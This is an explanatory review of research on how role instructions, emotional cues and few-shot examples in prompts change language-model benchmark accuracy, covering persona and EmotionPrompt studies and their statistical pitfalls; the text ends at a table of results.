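# Role Instructions, Emotional Cues and Few-Shot Examples in Prompts: What the Evidence Shows About Their Effects on Model Output

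## The three prompt components and how their effects are measured

Role instructions, emotional cues and few-shot examples are three kinds of text that people add to a prompt, the input to a language model, without changing the question itself. A role instruction tells the model who it is ("You are an expert lawyer"). An emotional cue adds feeling or urgency ("This is very important to my career"). Few-shot examples are sample questions with their answers, placed before the real question. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) lists 58 techniques for text prompts from the research literature. In *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of the prompts that programmers write into their software, role instructions were the most common technique, accounting for over 45% of all uses of a technique. Requests for structured output came second at 12.9%, and examples of the desired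 output made up 3.34%.

### Why added words can change an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes the probability of each possible next token from all the text so far, including the prompt. The software running the model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Any sentence in the prompt, even an irrelevant one, shifts the probabilities a little, and occasionally this changes an answer, for example from (B) to (C).

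Predicting text well takes a lot of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a document that contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs to be able to do long multiplication.

Developers begin with this kind of training, and a model that has had no other is a base model. It only continues text, so it may respond to a bare exam question with another exam question. Further training on instructions and conversations turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind an ordinary chat assistant. A reasoning model has also been trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Olmo 3, a family of openly published models from the Allen Institute for AI, includes all three types. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in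 *Olmo 3*, trained a base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained it further into an Instruct version, which gives short, direct responses, and a Think version, which first writes out intermediate steps. The distinction between the types is a bit blurry because the team also mixed instruction data and reasoning traces into a late stage of the base training.

The effect of adding a component depends on how the model was trained. With a base model, only the prompt can indicate that an answer should come next and what it should look like. An instruction-tuned model is already trained to answer, and a reasoning model also writes out the steps that a worked example would demonstrate.

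Chat products lay the text out as a transcript between a user and an assistant, and the model continues the assistant's side. The user message, which the person types, usually follows a system prompt, a block of standing instructions from the developer. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes one that opens every conversation in the company's Claude apps, supplies current information and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. According to OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, that company's models give the developer's instructions priority over the user's. Role instructions tend to sit in the system prompt and emotional cues in the user message, while examples can go in either. Studies that appear to test the same component may therefore have put it in different places.

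### One exam question, four prompts

The table shows an invented exam question in its plain form and with each of the three components.

| Version | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Plain | Which organ produces insulin? (A) liver (B) pancreas (C) kidney (D) spleen |
| With a role instruction | You are an expert in biology. Which organ produces insulin? (A) liver (B) pancreas (C) kidney (D) spleen |
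| With an emotional cue | This is very important to my career. Which organ produces insulin? (A) liver (B) pancreas (C) kidney (D) spleen |
| With two few-shot examples | Which organ pumps blood? (A) lung (B) heart (C) stomach (D) skin. Answer: B. Which organ makes urine? (A) kidney (B) heart (C) pancreas (D) lung. Answer: A. Which organ produces insulin? (A) liver (B) pancreas (C) kidney (D) spleen. Answer: |

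A persona is the character, occupation or trait that a role instruction assigns, and it need not be an expert. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. They used the templates "You are a/an {role}" and "You are talking to a/an {role}". The second template describes the listener and leaves the model's identity open, so it is closely related to a role instruction but isn't one.

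"Emotional cue" covers praise, encouragement, urgency, threats and stated feelings, as long as the task stays the same. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested cues for six emotions in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* To keep the task the same, they had a language model write the cues and told it not to alter the numbers, names, difficulty or facts in the question. They put one cue sentence directly before each question. In a side experiment, they used minimal cues like "I am extremely angry."

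A prompt with no examples is called zero-shot. Few-shot examples can give only the answer, as in the table, or include the reasoning as well, which makes them worked-solution examples. In a worked-solution example from Schulhoff and colleagues, a man has two baskets of three balls each, and the sample answer multiplies two by three before giving the total of six.

A role instruction might make a model more likely to write as an expert would, because its training text includes expert writing along with a great deal of amateur writing. Marks and colleagues offer a theory that supports this expectation, though they are unsure how complete it is. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters while it trains on raw text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. But if later training has already made the Assistant a knowledgeable helper, "You are an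 expert" has little left to change. A role instruction also cannot supply a fact that the model never learned.

The argument for emotional cues is looser. People often reply with more care when they hear that something matters, and a model trained on their exchanges might do the same. But the training text also includes people writing badly under pressure.

Few-shot examples are the most straightforward of the three components. Schulhoff and colleagues show a prompt that reads "2+2: four", then "4+5: nine", then "8+0:". The examples make clear that the model should add the numbers and write the result in words, though the prompt never says so. They add that "learn" can be misleading here, since the examples may only specify a task the model could already do. Experiments that separate these components can test such explanations, and some have had unexpected results.

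### Measuring the difference

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and accuracy is the share that a model gets right. Zheng and colleagues drew 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection covering subjects from the natural sciences to law. Other benchmarks use open-ended problems with checkable answers, such as school mathematics problems.

Measuring a component's effect on accuracy requires a baseline, which is the model's accuracy on the same questions without the component. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance and found that some had no such baseline. Without one, a study can show that a lawyer persona does better than a plumber persona on legal questions, but not whether either does better than no persona. Baselines also differ between studies.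 Zheng and colleagues used the question alone, while Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, used "You are a helpful assistant.", which is itself a mild role instruction.

The difference between two accuracies is measured in percentage points. A rise from 70% to 73% is three points. It is also a relative increase of about 4%, and reporting it that way can make the gain sound bigger.

The best way to get at the difference is a paired comparison, in which every question goes to the model both with and without the component. Hard questions are then equally hard on both sides and question difficulty cancels out. Kassis, who compared long profession-specific system prompts with the one-line baseline, kept the user message identical and computed, for *n* questions,

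$$\Delta = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_{i,\text{with}} - Y_{i,\text{without}}\right)$$

where *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Questions that come out the same both ways add zero to the sum, so the result depends entirely on the ones that flip. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and a model gets 700 right under both prompts and 230 wrong under both. The component rescues 40 of the remaining 70 and spoils the other 30. Accuracy goes from 73% to 74%, a gain of one point. McNemar's test, which Kassis also used, looks only at the flips and works out how often pure chance would divide them at least this unevenly. For 40 against 30 the answer is more than a quarter of the time, so the gain is weak evidence of anything.

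The same prompt can also get different answers on different runs, because the software usually picks among the probable tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the software should always pick the most probable token. But *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which outputs still varied on hosted services that should have been deterministic.

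Variation between runs is often about as large as the effects under study. Kassis ran one set of science questions three times and found differences of +1.8, 0.0 and +0.4 points between the long prompt and the baseline, so a single run could have shown a gain of nearly two points or none at all. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which uses a test based on a project-management exam, a model's best and worst runs under the same conditions differed by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Findings conflict partly because studies may use too few questions and runs to distinguish an effect from this noise.

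Essays, advice and explanations have no answer key, so researchers can't score them for accuracy. Instead, they have people rate the answers for qualities such as depth or clarity, or pick the better of two. Increasingly, they use a judge model, another language model that scores the answers. Judge models are cheap and fast, but they are biased, and a prompt component that makes answers longer or more technical may raise scores for that reason alone.

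### Correctness, style and reliability

Saying that a phrase "works" can mean that it makes answers more correct, that it changes their tone or form, or that it does either of these reliably. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

A prompt can change a response's style without changing its benchmark score, because benchmark scoring leaves out most of what the model writes. Kassis's scoring rules use only the final answer field of each response, so a role instruction could have made the explanations richer or more pompous without changing the score. Ratings can miss errors, since an answer can read as more expert and still be wrong. A prompt can also improve one aspect of style and worsen another. Kassis cites a 2026 study by Xiao and colleagues in which persona prompts raised the answers' depth of expertise, as rated by a judge model, but lowered their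 clarity.

Format is hard to place in either category. The same scoring rules counted any response that the program could not parse as wrong, which is normal practice. Under such rules, examples that teach the model to end with "Answer: B" can raise measured accuracy even if the model picks the right option no more often. This helps a program that has to read the output, but not someone who wants better medical answers.

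Testing reliability means asking a model the same question many times. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put 198 graduate-level science questions to two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and repeated every question 100 times under each prompt. They set three standards for counting a question as correct: right every time, right at least 90 times, and right at least 51 times. Under the standard prompt, the same set of GPT-4o answers beat random guessing by 5 percentage points on the strictest standard, 11 on the middle one and 22 on the loosest.

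They also removed the sentence that told the model how to format its answer. On the strictest standard, GPT-4o lost 8.6 points and GPT-4o mini lost 12.1. On the 51-of-100 standard, neither model's score changed significantly. The formatting sentence therefore seems to have made the answers more consistent without changing the majority answer much, and a test that asked each question once could not have separated the two effects.

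Meincke and colleagues then compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". Over the whole benchmark, the wording made almost no difference. Only one of six comparisons was significant, for the smaller model on the loosest standard. On individual questions, however, GPT-4o was right up to 61 percentage points more often with one wording and up to 63 points more often with the other. Gaps that large over 100 attempts are far too big to be chance, but they ran in both directions and cancelled out across the benchmark. A user who tried both wordings on a single question could therefore conclude that politeness generally helps or generally hurts.

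Luz de Araujo and colleagues define reliability more strictly for personas. An expert persona should do at least as well as no persona, an irrelevant detail such as a name or favourite colour should change nothing, and a relevant detail should move results in the expected direction, so that a persona with a graduate education outscores one with only primary school. For irrelevant details, they report the worst case, which is the name or colour that leaves accuracy furthest below the no-persona baseline. An average would hide swings like those Meincke and colleagues found, where large gains and large losses cancel out.

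## Benchmark tests of role instructions

### Early reports of gains

In 2023, three teams reported that role instructions improve a model's answers. In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write a description of a suitable expert for each request, after showing it three sample requests with matching descriptions. They then put the description in front of the request. GPT-4 compared the answers to 500 requests with and without the description, and rated the answer with it better 48.5% of the time and the plain answer better 23% of the time.

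This doesn't show that the expert answers were more correct. The requests had no answer key, and the judge may have been swayed by length, since the expert answers averaged 138 words and the plain ones 108. The descriptions also included material for the answers. For "Describe the structure of an atom", GPT-3.5 wrote over a hundred words about a physicist who could explain protons, neutrons, electron shells and the forces in the atom, which is most of an outline for the answer. Xu and colleagues also tried using a single fixed sentence to ask the model to answer as an expert in the field, which is closer to what people type. This left the average length of the answers practically unchanged.

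*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports a later attempt to reproduce the result, with accuracy as the measure. The average gain from ExpertPrompting across a set of reasoning benchmarks was only about 1%, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five (*p* = .21).

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, did score answers for accuracy, and they found much larger gains. They used the June 2023 GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and set up the role in a short dialogue before the question. For mathematics, the user's first message told the model that it was an excellent math teacher and that the user was one of its students. A scripted reply then accepted the role, in wording the team had picked from several replies the model produced. Across 12 reasoning benchmarks,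 this method beat asking the question alone on ten and roughly tied on two, where the question alone already scored above 97%.

With a role, ChatGPT's accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, rose from 53.5% to 63.8%. The largest gain, from 23.8% to 84.2%, was on Last Letter, a task of joining the last letters of several words. Expertise probably had little to do with that gain. On Last Letter and two other tasks, ChatGPT normally answered straight away, but with a role it wrote out the steps first. Kong and colleagues concluded that the role implicitly triggers step-by-step reasoning. The phrase "Let's think step by step", which assigns no role, also raised accuracy a great deal on these tasks. On one about coin flips, the phrase raised accuracy from 55.2% to 98.8%, compared with 89.4% for the role.

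The gains also depended heavily on the model. The same Last Letter prompt added 60 points for ChatGPT but only 7 for Llama-2-70B-Chat and 3 for Vicuna-33B, two openly available models.

Kong and colleagues then varied the role on AQuA. The math teacher did best at 63.8%, and a "math rookie" did worst at 45.3%, below the plain question. Oddly, a police officer and a farmer both scored 59.8%, well above the plain question and only one correct answer behind a mathematician (60.2%) on the 254-question test set. The model also solved six more problems when the scripted reply ended with "Let's dive into the world of mathematics and explore its wonders together!" than when that sentence was missing, though the sentence seems to contain nothing that would help with algebra.

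Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) tested Vicuna-13B on MMLU questions in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, using the phrase "If you were a {persona}, which answer would you choose?" For high school computer science, the persona could be an expert in that subject, in another science or technology subject, or in a distant field such as the humanities. The model scored higher when the persona was an expert in the subject being tested than when it was an expert in another field.

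Luz de Araujo and colleagues later listed this study among those without a no-persona baseline, so playing the wrong expert may have made the model worse, rather than playing the right one making it better. Another experiment by Salewski and colleagues makes this plausible, because some personas evidently lowered performance. Vicuna played a game in which it chose ten times in a row between two options with unknown average payouts. It earned less with the persona of a 2- or 4-year-old than with that of a 13- or 20-year-old.

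### Two versions of one study

Zheng, Pei and Jurgens tested roles on a much larger scale in *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?* and included a control prompt that had only the question. The first version of the paper, from November 2023, reported that interpersonal roles such as friend or mentor "consistently" improved performance. In October 2024 the team, now with two more authors, published a revised version titled *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. It reached the opposite conclusion, that none of the 162 personas did significantly better than no persona.

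| | Version of November 2023 | Version of October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | FLAN-T5-XXL, LLaMA-2-7b-chat and OPT-IML 1.3B | Nine, from the Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families |
| MMLU questions | 2,457 | 2,410 |
| Templates for each role | Six | Four |
| Position of the role in chat models | Inside the instructions, next to the question | In the system prompt |
| Effect of adding a role | Accuracy at least 20% above the control | No persona significantly better than the control |

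In the revised version, each model had to answer more than 1.5 million prompts. To analyse the results, Zheng and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression, which in outline looks like this:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{persona}} + u_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon$$

Here β₀ is the accuracy with no persona, and β for each persona is how much that persona raises or lowers it. The term *u* accounts for some models being better than others, and ε is the remaining noise. A helpful persona would have a β reliably above zero, and the team found none.

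The reason the result changed is hard to identify because the team replaced the models, the questions and the prompt format together. One likely factor is that the 2023 prompts differed in more than the role. For LLaMA 2 and OPT, the prompts with a role included the phrase "a role-playing context followed by a multiple-choice question", while the control prompt referred only to the question. For FLAN-T5, the template with a role has a slot for the answer options, but the control template does not. This may be a notation error, but if the control prompts did omit the options, that alone could explain much of the gain for FLAN-T5.

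The older finding is still cited. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats the two versions as separate studies and cites the 2023 one for the claim that roles such as "friend" outperform "helpful assistant".

Choosing a persona to suit each question might improve accuracy even if no single persona helps on average. Zheng and colleagues tested four automatic ways to choose one. They picked the role whose wording was most similar to the question, trained one classifier to recognise the question's subject and another to predict the best role directly, and asked a model to choose its own role. Accuracy would have risen considerably if they had known in advance which persona would succeed on each question, but with 162 personas tried on every question, some will succeed by luck. In the revised version of the paper,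 the automatic methods often did no better than picking a persona at random.

They also looked for properties that made some roles better than others. The strongest association with accuracy, by far, was the prompt's similarity to the question. How common the role's name is in books and how predictable the prompt is to the model were only weakly associated with accuracy. This may mean that a role helps a little when it mentions the topic. Another analysis compared the internal vectors that the models computed for different personas. These were nearly identical across personas in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and further apart in the older Flan-T5. This is weak evidence that a short role instruction hardly changes how newer models process a prompt, because vectors from language models are often very similar anyway.

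### Personas compared with paraphrases

Any change to a prompt moves some answers. To tell the effect of a persona from the effect of new wording, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, built a special control. They asked GPT-4 for 29 paraphrases of "helpful assistant" and used these and the original phrase as 30 control personas. Since all 30 mean the same thing, any differences between them come from wording alone. The team compared them with 162 real personas and with an empty prompt on seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. (The 162 personas come from a different list than Zheng and colleagues', despite the number.)

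The control personas scored close to the empty prompt, while the real personas' scores varied much more. For each model and dataset, Luz de Araujo and Roth ran Cochran's Q test, an extension of McNemar's test to more than two conditions, and found every time that the choice of persona affected which questions the model got right. The largest gap was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, where GPT-3.5's best persona outscored its worst by 38.56 percentage points. The worst was a person with a fascist ideology, which suggests that the model was answering in character. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, had the smallest gap between personas, at 4.58 points.

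Personas can affect results more than paraphrases can, but they seem mostly to make them worse. To see whether suitable expert personas help, Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked all the prompts by their average accuracy on MMLU across the models, with 1 as the best rank. Where a group has several expert personas, the table gives their average rank, with the best rank in brackets.

| Subject | No persona, on that subject | Matching experts, on that subject | No persona, on all of MMLU | Matching experts, on all of MMLU |
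|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2 | 4 (1) | 1 | 75 (64) |
| Computer science | 22 | 22.7 (5) | 1 | 60.3 (37) |
| Psychology | 3 | 1 | 1 | 56 |
| Health | 1 | 58.6 (4) | 1 | 90.6 (32) |

No persona beat the empty prompt on the benchmark as a whole. The best legal, technical and psychological personas beat it on their own subjects, but the average legal or technical persona did not. The health personas, which included doctors, nurses and surgeons, did far worse on average than no persona on health questions. Someone who writes "You are a doctor" can't know beforehand whether it is one of the better or worse medical personas.

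### Names, colours and levels of expertise

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo and colleagues turned their three requirements for a reliable persona into formulas. Let *M*(*p*, *T*) be the accuracy of a model with persona *p* on task *T*, and let ∅ stand for no persona. The advantage of a persona is then

$$\text{Adv}(p, T) = M(p, T) - M(\varnothing, T)$$

Telling a model to act as an expert in the subject should either improve its performance or leave it unchanged. The paper argues that a good model should be competent without being told to be, so it does not require a gain.

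For a set *I* of irrelevant personas, robustness is the advantage of the worst one:

$$\text{Rob}(I, T) = \min_{p \in I} \text{Adv}(p, T)$$

This number should be zero. Taking the worst of a dozen personas lowers it even if the differences between them are pure noise, so slightly negative values mean little.

Fidelity applies to personas with a natural order, such as levels of education. The researchers ranked the personas by the level they describe and by the accuracy they produced, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ:

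$$\text{Fid}(P) = \tau\left(O_{\text{expected}}(P),\, O_{\text{observed}}(P)\right)$$

Kendall's τ takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Six education levels make 15 pairs. If accuracy followed the expected order except for one swap between neighbouring levels, τ would be (14 − 1)/15, or about 0.87. τ ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match.

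The team tested nine open models from the Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions in total. The tasks covered 14 academic subjects from a harder version of MMLU, seven areas of competition mathematics, school word problems, misconceptions and four reasoning tasks. Some expert personas were fixed for a whole task, such as "You are an expert in biology". A model wrote the others for each question at three levels of detail, for example an expert in history, in ancient history, or in Minoan civilization.

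Expert personas met the first requirement on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert, but a task counted as a success even if the persona made no significant difference. The best case was Llama-3.1-70B with expert personas of medium detail, which improved significantly on 37% of the tasks and got worse on none. Gemma-2-27B did significantly worse on 22% of the tasks when it played the most specialised experts, and better on half as many.

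Across all models, the fixed experts and the broad ones written for each question had no significant effect, while the more specialised ones produced significant gains. But a specialised expert can amount to a hint. The sample prompts given to the model that wrote the experts pair a problem about the diameter and area of a pizza with an expert in "computing the area of a circle". For a task that asks models to answer from a passage that contradicts what they know, the sample specialist is an expert in applying information from a text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which restates the task's instruction. This was one of the tasks on which expert roles improved accuracy, or at least did not reduce it, in every model. On physics and engineering, expert roles reduced accuracy or made no difference.

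Irrelevant details gave much worse results. The team gave the models one of twelve names, such as Alexander, Fatima or Yumi, or told them that their favourite colour was one of six. The worst name or colour significantly changed accuracy on between 14% and 59% of the tasks, depending on the model, and usually lowered it. The largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Bigger models were no more robust, and one of the two worst results came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a persona works by calling up relevant knowledge, since a favourite colour has no connection to any.

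The effect of education level was somewhat closer to what one would expect. For the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy rose with the persona's education on 51% to 88% of the tasks. The smaller models and the whole Qwen family mostly showed no clear pattern. On average across all results, one step up in education raised accuracy by 0.7 points, and one step up in specialisation raised it by 0.8 points. Each step towards a closer match between the expert's field and the task raised it by only 0.2 points.

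Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested remedies. In one version, the prompt stated that attributes irrelevant to the task should not affect the answer. In another, the model answered first without a persona and then revised its answer in character. Both measures made the two largest models more robust while preserving the benefit of expertise, but they hurt the smaller models more than they helped them.

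### What an answer key can and cannot measure

Kong and colleagues found large gains and Zheng and colleagues found none, partly because Zheng and colleagues told their chat models to reply with only the number of the chosen option. Salewski and colleagues used the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D as the first token. In both tests, a role can change the answer only by changing which option the model favours before it writes any reasoning. These tests are a good way to check whether "You are a lawyer" makes legal facts easier for the model to retrieve, and the evidence is that it mostly doesn't. But they can't detect the effect that Kong and colleagues observed, in which the role led the model to write out its reasoning. A reasoning model does that anyway, so it should gain little from this effect.

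Scoring against an answer key also doesn't measure style, which is often what people want from a role, as when they ask for a patient teacher. Luz de Araujo and colleagues list using only questions with a known answer as a limitation of their study. They also gave each persona only one attribute, while real system prompts often combine a profession, a tone and a list of duties.

If a persona changes some answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, affecting 7% of 2,410 questions in total, chance alone can move the difference in accuracy for one model and one template by up to about one point either way. A test of this size can therefore rule out the ten-point gains of 2023, but not a gain of half a point, which might matter to a company that answers a million questions a day.

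Harm from role instructions is easier to detect, but some of it may reflect changes in answer format rather than worse reasoning. Khan and colleagues had models answer AQuA's algebra problems as a poet, and Gemma2-9b's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 3.9%. AQuA questions have five options, so a model that had only lost its ability to do algebra would score about 20% by guessing. A score of 3.9% suggests that the scoring program often couldn't find an answer in the model's responses.

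### Tests from late 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania reported in *Prompting Science Report 4* that expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic benchmarks. Experts in the wrong field sometimes lowered it, and personas with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler, often did. According to *Basil et al 2025*, a reader's published notes on the report, the six models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini. As in older studies of earlier models, a role could make a model perform worse but rarely made it perform better.

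Training models to follow instructions more closely may also make the problem worse. Search Engine Journal reported that a 2026 study known as PRISM found the largest losses of factual accuracy in the models most optimised for following instructions.

The main recent claim of large gains comes from Khan and colleagues, who tested 20 models on seven benchmarks in October 2026. They combined "You are an expert [role]" with a request to think step by step, and placed the role before the question, after it, or on both sides. They compared this method with two other prompts, the plain question and the question followed by "Let's think step by step". They report gains of up to 44 percentage points, and their method beat the better of the two comparison prompts in about two thirds of the model-benchmark pairs.

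Those figures are biased towards the role prompts, because Khan and colleagues report only the best combination of role and position for each pairing. On the smaller OpenAI models they tried eight roles in three positions, so they were comparing the best of 24 prompts with two fixed ones, and the best of 24 will usually look good by luck alone. They ran each prompt once, did no paired significance tests, and caution against reading much into single-digit gains on small datasets. On AQuA, GPT-4.1 scored 2.4 points higher with a role than with the plain question, a difference of six problems.

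The 44-point gain came from Gemma3-12b on AQuA, which scored 23.2% with "Let's think step by step" and 67.3% with a role. With the plain question, it scored 20.9%, about what guessing would give. But the same model solved 86% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K without a role, so it could clearly do some algebra. The scoring program most likely misread its answers on AQuA. Khan and colleagues' program searched for a phrase such as "The answer is" and, if it found none, picked out a token that fitted the expected format, such as a capital letter from A to E. A role could therefore have raised the score by changing how the model laid out its answers, without making it any better at algebra. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the same model fell from 85.4% with the plain question to 51.4% with a role, and the layout of the answers may also explain that drop.

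A side experiment by Khan and colleagues on six models is less exposed to these problems. They kept their best prompt and replaced the word "expert" with "amateur". Accuracy fell for all six models on all three benchmarks, by as much as 20.6% on OpenBookQA for the small Llama3.2-3b. Removing "expert" also lowered accuracy in most cases, though usually by less. They had chosen the prompts with "expert" for their high scores, so any change was likely to look like a loss, but the consistently poorer results for "amateur" match what Kong and colleagues saw with their math rookie role.

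None of these tests settles how role instructions affect the strongest models of late 2026. Khan and colleagues left out reasoning models, and their newest model, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025. Basil and colleagues used o4-mini, which was released the same month. Lennart Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers, expects little from personas on newer systems. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, he says people assumed that personas would really help when language models first came out, "but it matters less today".

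## Benchmark tests of emotional cues

### EmotionPrompt and the 115% figure

Research on emotional cues also began with reports of large gains. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced EmotionPrompt, which adds a phrase of encouragement or pressure to a prompt. They reported that it raised models' scores by 8% on one group of tasks and by 115% on another. Both figures are relative increases for the best of eleven phrases, so a user who picks one phrase shouldn't expect gains that large.

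The team drew the phrases from three areas of psychology. Research on self-monitoring, the way people adjust their behaviour to how others see them, led to "This is very important to my career" and "You'd better be sure." Social cognitive theory, in which people try harder when they believe they can succeed, led to encouragement such as "Embrace challenges as opportunities for growth." Research on how people manage their emotions by reconsidering a situation fits phrases like "Are you sure?" Li and colleagues admit that the analogy with people is imperfect. According to the psychological studies they cite, emotional stimuli can change people's behaviour and attitudes but don't simply make them reason better.

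Two of the eleven phrases change the task, so they don't really qualify as emotional cues. One asks the model for a confidence score between 0 and 1. The other, the longest of the eleven, asks for a confidence score and a brief explanation of the main reasons before it mentions the user's career. This longest phrase also performed best on the harder group of tasks, where having to give reasons might help regardless of the emotional wording.

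The easier group was 24 tasks from the Instruction Induction collection, such as making a word plural or adding two numbers, scored by accuracy. The harder group was 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, such as spotting logical fallacies, scored on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and a human expert gets 100. The six models ranged from Flan-T5-Large, which has 780 million parameters, to GPT-4. Each task had one plain prompt written by people and one written by APE, a program that uses a language model to write prompts. The table gives the average scores over all six models.

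| Tasks and plain prompt | Plain prompt | Average of the 11 phrases | Best of the 11 phrases | Relative gain of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, human-written | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 | 7% |
| Instruction Induction, machine-written | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 | 7% |
| Instruction Induction with five examples, human-written | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 | 9% |
| Instruction Induction with five examples, machine-written | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 | 8% |
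| BIG-Bench, human-written | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 17% |
| BIG-Bench, machine-written | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 213% |

The 8% is the average of the first four relative gains, and the 115% is the average of the last two. Nearly all of the 115% comes from the machine-written BIG-Bench prompts, with which the models did hardly better than guessing. The models gained about five points on a 100-point scale, which is a large relative gain only because they started at 2.39.

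Picking the best phrase after seeing the scores also inflates the gains. If a phrase had no real effect but flipped ten answers at random on a 100-question task, the score would typically move about three points up or down, and the best of eleven such phrases would beat the plain prompt by about five. The average phrase is a fairer guide. With human-written prompts and no examples, it added a third of a point on Instruction Induction, and it lowered GPT-4's score from 80.75 to 78.96. It added about two points when the prompt also contained examples.

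Li and colleagues also report that EmotionPrompt made answers to TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions 19% more truthful and 12% more informative. These numbers match the average percentage-point gains when one picks the best phrase separately for each model and measure. For ChatGPT, the phrase that produced the most informative answers raised the share of informative answers from 53% to 94% but lowered the share of truthful ones from 75% to 61%. When the prompt asked Vicuna-13B whether that was its final answer and suggested another look, all of its answers were truthful but none were informative. An answer that makes no claim can't be false, so the cue may simply have made Vicuna's answers evasive.

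### NegativePrompt

*NegativePrompt* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested ten negative phrases and also reported gains, although discouragement should probably hurt models if encouragement helps them for the same reason it helps people. The phrases included "Perhaps this task is just beyond your skill set" and "Everyone else managed to do it; why can't you?" A few expressed only the user's own mood, such as boredom with repetitive tasks. The paper's theory was that an insult creates an uncomfortable conflict, or a wish to catch up with others, and that the model then works harder to resolve it.

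On the same 45 tasks and five of the six models, Wang and colleagues found improvements of 12.89% on Instruction Induction and 46.25% on BIG-Bench. These are also relative gains for the best phrase. With human-written prompts on Instruction Induction, the average phrase lowered the score from 56.08 to 54.37 without examples but raised it from 59.47 to 64.15 with them.

The two papers also report different scores for Llama 2 on Instruction Induction when the prompt has no cue. Without examples, it scored 33.46 in the first paper and 54.85 in the second. With five examples in the prompt, it scored 5.08 in the first and 59.39 in the second. GPT-4 and Flan-T5 scored almost the same in both papers, so the tasks were probably the same, and the Llama 2 difference may come from a different model size or a different way of reading its answers. The drop from 33.46 to 5.08 most likely means the model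 had trouble with the format. Differences like these are much larger than any effect of the phrases.

Praise and insults both seemed to help, which is a reason to doubt the psychological explanation. One alternative is that any extra sentence helps a little, whatever its emotional content. Another is that the best of ten or eleven phrases will look helpful by chance, even if none of them are.

### Six emotions on six benchmarks

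In 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested three newer models, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, at temperature zero. Before each question, they added a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, such as "I feel like crying over this mess." They compared each emotion with the plain question rather than reporting only the best emotion. The six benchmarks covered school mathematics, medical exam questions, reading comprehension, everyday science, social situations and a mix of hard reasoning tasks.

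Most of the changes in accuracy were close to zero, especially on the mathematics and medical questions. The emotional sentences tended to lower accuracy slightly on OpenBookQA, the science benchmark, and some emotions caused drops on the hard reasoning tasks. The changes varied most on SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. No emotion was consistently best there, and the same one could help one model and hurt another. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a stated feeling interacts more with questions about feelings and intentions. This is a reasonable guess, but their experiment doesn't test it directly.

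They give exact figures for GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, on which they also tested a fourth model, GPT-OSS. Each range in the table runs from the worst result among the six emotions to the best.

| Model | No cue | Emotional sentence before the question | Paraphrased question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.97% | 94.62–95.42% | 88.36–93.47% |
| GPT-OSS | 94.67% | 92.87–94.90% | 86.96–92.19% |
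| Llama 3.3 | 95.00% | 94.62–95.12% | 87.18–93.32% |
| Qwen3 | 93.93% | 93.74–94.15% | 86.66–92.65% |

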